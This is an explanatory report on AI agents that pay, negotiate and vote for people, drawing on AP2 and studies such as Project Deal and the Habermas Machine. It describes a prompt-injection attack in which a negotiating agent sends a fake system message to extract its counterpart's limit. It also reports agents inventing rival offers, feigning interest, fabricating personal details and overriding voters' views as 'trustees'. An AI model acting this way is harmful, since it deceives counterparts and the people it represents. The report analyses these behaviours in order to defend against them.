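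These checks are meant to stop an unauthorized purchase from going through, whereas a fine punishes a breach afterward. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides an LLM's instructions, so it treats every LLM as a potential attacker. In one of its examples, the agent may buy a particular sneaker from one shop for up to $200. If an attacker took over this agent, the checks should still block a payment of $250 or a purchase from another shop, but they wouldn't stop the agent from buying the sneaker within these limits the day before a sale.

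### "Close to the main stage"

The signature proves what the user approved, which may not be what they meant. The documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and adds, "make sure we're close to the main stage". The number of tickets and the maximum price can go straight into the mandates, although the user might have meant $1,000 before fees. But none of the limits that AP2 defines can express "close to the main stage", so the agent has to translate it into a list of acceptable tickets, perhaps everything in blocks A to D. If the user considers block D far away, every signature and check will still succeed when the agent buys seats there. How the agent works out what the user wants is outside the specification's scope.

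open-experiments' *AP2 INTEGRATION* describes an earlier version of the protocol, in which the mandate included a sentence such as "Buy concert tickets under $500, close to stage". Signing that sentence preserves the user's own words, but a shop's software can't determine whether block D satisfies them. Someone would have to interpret them after the purchase. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin cites a related argument by the scholar LH Scholz, that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent may not adequately show what its principal intended. A record that contained both the original sentence and the agent's translation would let software check the limits and let a court see where the translation went wrong.

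AP2 has some safeguards against misunderstandings. The agent must tell the user what it thinks it should buy, and the user must approve this before leaving. This helps only if the agent is specific. "Two tickets close to the main stage" repeats the ambiguity, while "two tickets in blocks A to D, up to $1,000 including fees" gives the user something to correct. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm. Developers can define new kinds of limits, such as a maximum distance from the stage, but a shop has to reject any mandate with a limit its software doesn't recognize.

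Signed limits may spread beyond shopping. In October 2026, the news site The Insider, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was considering documents, signed by users, that would set out an agent's powers and limits when it negotiates for them. Anthropic declined to comment. An agent might negotiate an employment contract, for example, where it is easy to specify a minimum salary but hard to specify "reasonable hours".

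## Negotiating in natural language

An agent that negotiates for someone states intentions at every turn. "I'll pay $14" is an offer to act, and "that's my final price" is a statement that the agent will reject anything worse. People dividing up a job usually gain by understanding each other's plans, but a buyer and a seller want different prices, so each has a reason to hide or misstate what it would accept. Both still lose if they fail to agree on a deal that would have suited them.

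### BATNA and the range of possible agreement

A party's BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if there is no deal. Suppose you are selling a used lamp and a dealer will give you $12 for it. The dealer's offer is your BATNA, so your limit is $12, because at any lower price you would do better to sell to the dealer. The buyer can get an equally good lamp from a shop for $16, so the buyer's limit is $16. The range of possible agreement is between $12 and $16, where any price leaves both of you better off than no deal. At $14 you each gain $2.

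A better BATNA usually gets you a better price even if you never use it. If a neighbor offers you $15 for the lamp, your limit rises to $15, and splitting the remaining range evenly with the first buyer gives a price of $15.50. If the neighbor offers $17, no price suits both you and the first buyer, and you do better selling to the neighbor. An agent that closes every negotiation will therefore sometimes accept a deal worse than its BATNA.

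Most negotiations go through the same steps, which for your lamp might look like this:

1. The agent learns your limit and priorities, such as whether you need the lamp gone by Friday.
2. It estimates the buyer's limit, for example by looking up what shops charge.
3. It opens at a price that leaves room to move, say $18. The buyer opens at $10.
4. The two sides exchange offers and reasons. "The shade is cracked" can bring the price down, because it changes what the lamp is worth.
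5. Each side concedes, ideally in return for something.
6. The agent closes at $12 or more, or it walks away and sells to the dealer.

Builders of earlier negotiating programs often set the pace of concessions with a formula, which Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, give as their starting point. For a buyer, with time *t* running from 0 at the opening to 1 at the deadline:

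offer = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × *t*^(1/*e*)

The parameter *e* controls how early a buyer raises its offer. If a buyer opens at $10 and has a limit of $16, its offer halfway to the deadline is $11.50 when *e* is 0.5, $13 when *e* is 1, and $14.24 when *e* is 2. Unless its builder adds such a schedule, an LLM generates each offer as it writes the message.

Language matters more when negotiators have several issues to settle. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about the length of the lease and the use of a parking space. For the landlord, getting the preferred lease is worth 8 points and getting the parking space is worth 2. For the tenant, the values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If the landlord decides the lease and the tenant gets the parking space, each gets 8. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling. To find it, the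 two sides have to learn each other's priorities, which they can do most quickly by asking.

### What a short interview leaves out

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

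One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but asking him what he owned would have stopped the purchase. A signed spending mandate would have allowed it as long as the price was within the limit.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns from such a conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books, and on average their agents' rankings put 61% of the pairs (about 27 of 45) in the same order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat, but random guessing would average 50%.

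Anthropic concluded that the book market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their users, rather than because they traded badly. Builders who have time to improve only one part of such an agent should probably start with the interview.

### Worse deals that nobody noticed

Project Deal also tested whether it matters which model negotiates for you. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

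People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In the market that counted, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so using Haiku instead of Opus for both buying and selling would cost a person about $14. This estimate could be too high, because Opus agents may have found better trading partners as well as bargained harder.

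Some of the difference came from the opening price, as the sale of one lab-grown ruby shows. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40, which already ruled out the price Opus got, and then let a buyer talk it down to $35.

The participants didn't notice the disadvantage, even though they saw the outcomes of all four markets before learning which one was real. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That comparison is weak evidence either way, since about 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to stand out from chance. The fairness ratings are more convincing. A price of $38 for a broken bike can seem reasonable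 to someone who doesn't know that another agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

Outside an experiment, people rarely see that second price. A company that offers negotiating agents could produce one by simulating the same negotiation with different models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) instead uses a supply-chain bargaining problem whose best strategies economists have already worked out, and compares nine models with that solution over 2,160 negotiations. This comparison can show that an agent fell short even if no other model did better.

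### Warm agents and ruthless agents

The instructions an agent receives can matter a lot when every agent runs on the same model. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins invited people from over 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had the agents bargain with each other over prices and over contracts with several issues. The study appeared in PNAS in June 2026 and covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to GlobeNewswire (2026). Agents designed to be warm, meaning friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, consistently did better than cold ones.

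*Advancing AI Negotiations*, a preprint by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), covers about 120,000 negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents and shows where the advantage came from. Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, meaning assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests. The table applies the preprint's regression results to two agents with a dominance score of 0, one with a warmth score of 0 and the other with a score of 100.

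| | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a deal, price only | 55% | 73% |
| Chance of a deal, several issues | 57% | 73% |
| Points per completed deal, several issues | 1,804 | 1,744 |
| Points per negotiation, several issues | 1,199 | 1,458 |

The warm agent earned about 3% less per deal but over 20% more per negotiation, because far fewer of its negotiations ended without a deal. When price was the only issue, warmth also produced more deals, but it had no statistically clear effect on the agent's earnings.

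These averages come from instructions that people wrote freely, so the warm ones may also have been better in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in individual outcomes, so there is little reason to expect a large gain from adding "be friendly" to a prompt.

The agent called The Art of the Deal had the lowest possible warmth score and the highest possible dominance score. Its instructions were to lie, threaten and attack, and to never show weakness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 scored high on both warmth and dominance. Its creator told it to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it learned to get as much as it could out of the deal. This worked well and left the other agents satisfied, so a friendly tone is poor evidence that an agent is making concessions.

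The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Its instructions had it write out its role and goals, how much each issue mattered, an acceptable price range, its walk-away point, what the other side probably wanted, and which strategy suited the situation. They also included safeguards to keep the other agent from seeing these notes. Negotiation courses teach people to prepare like this, but few would do it in full so many times in a row. In the preprint's data, NegoMate reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. It ranked even higher for the total value of its deals and for how the other side felt afterward.

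### When being ruthless can pay

Aggressive instructions made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more. Once Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less. The agents did follow instructions about style. For example, one haggled all week as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its user had asked it to. In the book exchange, too, the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did.

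The results of the competition and the two markets conflict less than they seem to. One employee's instruction to "Negotiate hard and lowball at first" is much milder than an order to deceive and threaten. The markets were also too small for a modest effect to show.

An impasse also hurt an agent more in the competition than in Project Deal. In the competition, an agent had one partner per negotiation, and the organizers had reminded every agent that it could walk away. In Project Deal, an agent that drove off one colleague's agent could turn to another. Suppose a ruthless seller of your lamp gets $15 but closes only 60% of negotiations, while a friendly one gets $14 and closes 95%. With a single buyer, the ruthless seller gains an average of $1.80 over the dealer's price (0.6 × $3), and the friendly one gains $1.90 (0.95 × $2). If each can try a second, equally interested buyer when the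 first leaves, the ruthless seller's chance of a sale rises to 84% and its average gain to $2.52, while the friendly seller's gain rises only to about $2.00. The ruthless seller's advantage would shrink if buyers shared trust scores and avoided sellers who bullied them.

How well a negotiating style works also depends on the other side's best alternative to a deal (BATNA). Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite an experiment with people in which showing anger won concessions only from negotiators with poor alternatives. A buyer who can get the same lamp next door has no reason to put up with threats. Research on warmth between people is divided, with one study finding that a warm style led to worse prices and another that displays of positive emotion helped close deals. Vaccaro and Curhan propose settling such questions by giving agents exact levels of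 warmth and dominance while varying the other side's alternatives. They suggest that warmth may help most early on, when the parties are building trust, and dominance near the end.

### Offers that ignore who needs the deal

Shah and colleagues used a simulated house sale to test whether LLMs ask for more when the other side is desperate, as a good negotiator does. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They had each of four small OpenAI models bargain with a copy of itself 100 times, then compared the results with those of people who had bargained over the same house.

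People typically settled at $230,000, which split the $10,000 of gains evenly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, so the seller gained nothing. Some of the sellers had revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

The researchers then varied how strong each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. In one version, the seller had plenty of interested buyers, and in another the seller had to sell during a recession. When the models had background facts about the house, a typical GPT-4o-mini pair still settled at $225,000 in all six versions. GPT-4.1-nano pairs settled at $233,800 or more in all six, even when the seller was desperate. Each model's prices seemed to stay toward one end of the range whatever the situation.

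The models tended more to stick to particular prices than to concede slowly. Shah and colleagues also measured rigidity, which is high when a negotiator makes its concessions in one short burst and low when it concedes steadily. In the original version of the sale, human buyers scored 0.64 and the four model buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. Model sellers scored 0.56 to 0.74, closer to the human sellers' 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini was the least rigid buyer, and it still got the house for the lowest price the seller would accept.

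Part of this may come from the prompts. The published prompts for the strong and weak buyers named $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that kept offering $225,000 was partly following its prompt. The models are also small and old. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but this conflicts with the clear gap between Opus and Haiku. The test is still worth copying. A builder can give an agent the same negotiation twice, once with a strong alternative and once with a weak one, and check whether its offers change.

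### Invented offers

Suppose you tell the lamp buyer that someone else has offered you $17, hoping to push up the price. The buyer can get a similar lamp for $16, so a buyer who believes you will go to the shop instead. You are left with the dealer's $12, which is $2 less than you would have made by selling to the buyer at $14. If you try to save the deal by accepting $15, you reveal that the other offer never existed, because you would not have turned down $17 to take $15.

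A smaller lie is more tempting. If the buyer believes you have a rival offer of $15 and splits the remaining range with you, the price is $15.50 and you gain $3.50 over the dealer's price. You could have gained $2 honestly, so the lie pays on average if the chance that it drives the buyer away is below about 43% (0.57 × $3.50 ≈ $2). A seller who really has a $15 offer doesn't take this risk, because they still get $15 if the buyer leaves.

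Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented alternatives 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. An LLM labeled the tactics, and labeling errors could account for gaps this small. The models invented alternatives more often when they had no background facts about the house, so giving an agent real facts to argue with may help. An operator can detect inventions by checking every rival offer, deadline and limit the agent mentions against its instructions. The buyer can't see those instructions, but can ask to see any rival offer in writing.

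Agents can also mislead without inventing an offer. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook, 2017) trained small neural networks to divide up books, hats and balls by chatting. The networks first imitated human negotiators and then practiced to get higher scores. Without being programmed to, some learned to feign interest in an item worth nothing to them so they could later "concede" it. Feigned interest is harder to expose than an invented offer, because no document shows what an item is worth to someone. It also undermines logrolling, which depends on each side describing its priorities truthfully.

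Agents sometimes make false claims that serve no purpose. In Project Deal, one agent was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog when it apologized for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The claim did no harm, but an agent that makes up details like this might also make up a delivery date.

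### Getting the other model to reveal its limit

An agent called Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other in the competition's preprint. It used prompt injection, sending the other side a message that looked like a system instruction and asked for three offers, from the opening one to the "best and final". According to GlobeNewswire, the message also promised that the sender would not see the answers, which was false. A lamp buyer's agent that complied would reveal $16 as its best offer, and the seller could then refuse anything below $15.99. Inject+Voss refused lower offers by answering each with "How am I supposed to do that?", a technique from a human negotiation handbook.

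The other agents rated Inject+Voss among the worst 4% to deal with, which lowered its overall rank. A company that negotiates with a supplier only once might not care about a poor rating. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent's creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations, so others may already know the trick.

A builder can protect the limit by keeping it out of the LLM's instructions and having a separate program approve or reject the final price. The model then has no figure to reveal, but it has to bargain without knowing the limit and may waste time on prices that the program will reject. Stronger models may resist such messages better than GPT-4o-mini did, so a builder should test the attack on the model they plan to use.

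### Bargaining with people

Almost all of these results come from agents bargaining with agents. A person won't list three secret offers just because a message looks like a system instruction. People also get tired, and they may resent a greedy offer enough to refuse it even when refusing leaves them worse off. Curhan, one of the competition's researchers, argues that people shouldn't be rude to negotiating bots just because they assume a bot has endless patience. The competition supports this only indirectly, because both the ruthless negotiators and those who walked away from them were agents.

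The competition also had people bargain with the submitted agents in a separate part. At the time of the preprint, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. People's ratings of the experience had a correlation of 0.54 with those of AI counterparts, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents that pleased other agents probably tended to please people too, but this doesn't show that they got the same prices with both. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that ranking the agents reliably with people would take at least 100 negotiations per agent, and they were still collecting data.

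*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, who traded colored chips in groups of three for real money, with groups of LLM agents given the same starting chips. The human and LLM groups created similar total gains. According to a summary by Vaccaro and Curhan, the LLMs made cautious proposals that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. If an LLM keeps making generous proposals to a person used to asking for more, the person will probably get the larger share. The experiment couldn't test this because no group included both people and LLMs.

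Vaccaro and Curhan say the evidence on bargaining between people and AI is mixed. They list *Haggling with a Bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), which compares human and LLM negotiation over supply contracts, among the studies that point to strong connections between bargaining with and without AI. They list *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), in which the two sides take turns making offers, among those that find important differences. *Talking Terms* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) could belong in either group, because its LLM agents mostly bargained like people but were more likely to reach a deal. This could make supply chains more efficient and the division of gains more unequal.

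A higher deal rate helps the principal only if the extra deals are better than its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Suppose an agent closes 95 of 100 negotiations where a person would close 80. If each of the 15 extra deals is worth $1 more than the BATNA, the principal gains $15. If the agent got those deals by accepting $2 less than the BATNA is worth, the principal loses $30, even though the deal rate is the same. The operator can tell these cases apart by recording each principal's BATNA before the negotiation and comparing every deal with it afterward.

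## Voting and deciding as a group through language

Members of a group usually have to live with one decision, even if they opposed it, whereas a seller who dislikes an offer can walk away. Suppose the 40 households in an apartment building must decide whether to turn their parking lot into a garden. An AI mediator could read everyone's views and draft a proposal for the residents to judge and vote on themselves. An AI representative would instead argue or vote for one resident, who might not be there. Residents can object if the mediator's draft shows that it misunderstood them, but a representative's misunderstanding will affect the vote unless the resident checks.

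### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common position

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach agreement through discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question:

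1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. An LLM drafts a set of candidate group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second LLM predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings like ballots in an election to choose which statements the group sees.
5. The members rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
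6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and runs the simulated election again. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The way the program counts the rankings matters because an LLM often drafts several nearly identical statements. Suppose five of nine people favor a garden and four favor parking. If three of the five put one garden statement first and two put a near copy first, the parking statement wins a simple count of first choices, 4 to 3 to 2. The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that prevents this kind of split. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. Both garden statements beat the parking one 5 to 4, so parking can't win.

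In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine with human mediators who had some training but weren't professionals. The mediators could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Neither the machine nor the mediators could revise their statements after critiques. In other groups, where participants did write critiques, they preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

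The researchers also measured how divided each group was by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side of an issue from the share on the larger side. A five-person group that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average after the discussions. One person changing sides moves a five-person group's score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one net change of side in every five discussions. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. However, the effect may not require an AI, because groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

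Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own positions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers checked whether slanted statements had caused such shifts and found no statistically significant link, but the estimate was slightly positive, so a small effect remains possible.

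### What has followed since 2024

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, an LLM that is now very old, but a stronger model is not automatically a better mediator. In 2024, the Chinchilla system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had only received instructions, mainly because the team had trained Chinchilla on people's rankings.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider how AI mediation could include far more people. A human reader can't easily check whether a statement reflects 1,000 opinions, and a system that maximizes approval across that many people may produce a bland one. They suggest dividing the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a common position at each table, and then combining the tables in groups of ten. People could check their own table's statement before it went further. The approach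 still needs testing.

They also warn that the system may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in nonstandard English. One remedy is to show people their predicted rankings and let them make corrections.

Public bodies have begun to use related tools. Washington, D.C., for example, deployed a platform called Deliberation.io in 2025. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomized experiment with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. The experiment separately varies whether AI helps people learn about an issue and whether it helps combine their views, so researchers can measure the effect of each use.

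Critics also object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A system that rewards agreement may hide a disagreement that people would rather keep arguing about. Tessler and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that a group statement can describe several views, and people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still differ.

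### Sending an agent to deliberate for you

With a mediator, everyone still has to read, write and rank. Habermolt, a public website, gives most of this work to AI representatives (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). Each agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file, its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those for which it judges it has enough information. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose one itself. The site picks the winning statement using the Schulze method. The user can edit the agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result.

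By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores for greater similarity. They did not have users vote themselves and compare those votes with their agents' votes, which would be the most direct way to measure fidelity (how accurately an agent represents its user).

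| How the agent produced the opinion | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory, on Habermolt | 766 | 0.745 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview about the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The agents may have been filling gaps in their knowledge of users with the LLM's usual answer. Storing more text about a user didn't seem to help, since opinions from agents with longer memories were slightly more like the others. Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, though, because the users may really have agreed. People who take an interview about a topic may also have more distinctive views on it.

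Only 8 of the 91 users whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Every week, the site emails users about an action that its software flags as one they might disagree with. When a user corrects the agent's memory, this affects future discussions but leaves earlier opinions on similar topics unchanged.

Low and colleagues also tested ten ways to produce a group statement. They conclude that designers face a trade-off between making specific proposals and producing statements that agents recognize as their own. The two LLMs that judged the statements disagreed sharply about the size of this trade-off. When a single LLM was instructed to write a specific statement, one judge preferred the result to a basic version for only 26% of the agents, and the other for 87%. Asking the users to judge the statements would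 be a better test.

### Who gets more influence

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people in the United States divide budgets among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, using that interview and four mock ones.

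On a ten-point scale, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Representatives therefore closed about half of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation (0.8 of 1.5 points). Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire.

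Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". These reports are useful, but a person can approve of an agent's arguments even if the agent would vote differently. Nobody discussed the budget with other people, so the experiment can't show how representatives compare with an ordinary meeting.

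The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. They compared the budget each simulated person wanted with the group's final budget. If someone wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the budgets are 80% alike.

The final budget was closer to a simulated person's wishes when they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state the numbers they wanted. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Unlike in an election, where every ballot counts equally, people with better models or more forceful instructions can gain an advantage when agents negotiate the result. A system can reduce this advantage by limiting message length, randomizing the speaking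 order and giving everyone the same model.

### Why shared bias matters more than random error

Using the same model for everyone has a drawback, because all the representatives may then make the same mistake. Suppose 52% of people favor a proposal, and each representative has a 10% chance of misreporting its user's view, whichever side the user is on. The expected vote in favor is:

0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 51.6%

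The errors mostly cancel out, especially in large groups. If the representatives err independently, the chance that the proposal fails to get a majority is about 36% with 100 voters, 5% with 1,000, and practically zero with 10,000.

Now suppose the representatives report every opponent correctly but misreport some supporters. The proposal loses its majority once they misreport about 4% of the supporters (0.02 / 0.52). Adding more voters doesn't help, because every error counts against the proposal.

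A single accuracy score would hide this problem, because the right side should win in the first case, where the representatives are 90% accurate, but the wrong side can win in the second, where they are about 98% accurate. A tester should therefore ask a large random sample of users to vote themselves, then count errors separately for supporters and opponents. A sample of 200 would be too small. It would include about 104 supporters, and a 4% error rate would produce only about four errors among them, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

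Bias can also grow as people influence one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange views through an AI that slants their messages. Each person's opinion shifts a little toward the slant and feeds into the next message, so the bias grows over time.

### Voting as you would, or for your own good

A representative can also depart from its user's view on purpose. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they think is best for their constituents. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 100 simulated American voters.

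As a delegate, the LLM predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or no vote would be for that voter in the short and long term, and a formula combined the estimates. Suppose it scores a fuel tax for one voter like this:

| Vote | Short term | Long term | Equal weights | 80% weight on long term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 30 | 70 | 50 | 62 |
| No | 60 | 50 | 55 | 52 |

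The representative votes no when the weights are equal, but yes when the long term gets more than 60% of the weight. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the vote without changing anything about the voter.

On contested issues, giving heavy weight to the long term moved each model's votes toward the position it took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its own position 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, while Claude Sonnet's matched 57% and 72% of the time. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The changes were largest for Republican and lower-income voters, so a trustee's bias can affect some groups more than others.

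Trustees also moved closer to experts on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Every model already agreed with the experts on these topics, so the same pull toward the model's own position could explain both results without any improvement in judgment. The models are also old, and no real voters judged whether the trustees had served their interests.

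A representative can use its knowledge without overruling anyone. It can vote as its user would, and tell the user beforehand about evidence that might change their mind.

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter that chose whatever it judged best for an organization's long-term growth, rather than representing a person. It voted on 3,383 proposals from organizations whose members vote online with digital tokens. Its choices often matched the members' votes, but that is weak evidence that it could represent any particular member.

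### Why people may mislead their own representative

Users have to tell even a perfectly loyal AI representative what they want, and this takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model how much two people choose to reveal to their representatives. Each representative starts with an assumption about what people usually want and moves toward its user's real preference as the user reveals more. The group's decision is the average of what the two representatives report.

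Suppose Alice and Bob share an office, and the AI assumes that people prefer 20°C. Alice wants 24°C. Her agent will report 22°C if she gives a short interview and 20°C otherwise. As in the model, her loss is the square of the difference between the temperature she wants and the one she gets.

| Bob's agent reports | Alice's loss without an interview | Alice's loss with an interview | Gain from the interview |
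| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22°C (Bob also wants it warmer) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 20°C (Bob has revealed nothing) | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 18°C (Bob wants it cooler) | 25 | 16 | 9 |

If Alice values the time and effort of the interview at 6, she will skip it when Bob's agent is already arguing for a warmer office. Chen and colleagues find more generally that people who agree tend to rely on each other's efforts, while people who disagree reveal more. A group of like-minded people can therefore end up with representatives that mostly report the AI's starting assumption.

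The model covers only how much people reveal, but averaging also rewards lying. Suppose Alice wants the office at 24°C, her agent will report whatever she tells it, and Bob's agent reports 20°C. If she tells her agent the truth, the office will be at 22°C. If she claims to want 28°C, it will be at 24°C. To get the temperature she wants, Alice has to lie to an agent that is honest with the group, but not to one that will exaggerate for her.

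Some voting rules can reduce this incentive. With an odd number of people, the group could use the middle value instead of the average. If three people want 20°C, 21°C and 24°C, the middle value is 21°C, and it stays there even if the third person claims to want 28°C. Rankings also prevent people from gaining influence by overstating how strongly they feel, which is one reason Tessler and colleagues prefer them. But people can still sometimes gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. Low and Duys add in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that someone could send several agents to Habermolt, which a better voting rule wouldn't prevent.

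In the simulated budget discussions, telling an agent to exaggerate its numbers gained less influence than telling it to state them plainly, but more than giving no numbers. Honest, specific instructions may therefore work best in a discussion, at least with those agents. The result doesn't show that they would also work best under a voting rule that people have learned to exploit.

### When asking for a view changes it

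An agent that interviews the user it represents may also influence what the user thinks. Low and Duys give the example of a parent deciding whether to support a social media ban for children under 15. The parent may lean toward the ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

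Strong evidence shows that AI can change people's minds when it tries to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers. It was roughly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Its advantage seems to come from providing more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

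These results show that an AI interviewer could have a large effect on people's views if the model has a slant or its operator wants a particular result. They don't measure how much an ordinary interview changes views, because an interviewer isn't supposed to persuade. Users may not notice this influence. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people rated an AI interviewer as impartial, but someone whose view has shifted may still think the questions were fair.

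In the budget experiment, people's own allocations changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when a representative took their place and 15.4 when they took part themselves. Some of this change may be healthy, since people are supposed to learn from a discussion, and some may be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

A builder can measure how the interview affects votes by randomly assigning half of users to vote before it and half after. If 52% of the first group and 49% of the second support a proposal, the interview may have changed the outcome. Reliably detecting a difference this small takes about 4,400 people per group. With fewer users, the builder can at least record each person's view before the interview and ask them to confirm any change.

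### Does a representative's vote count as consent?

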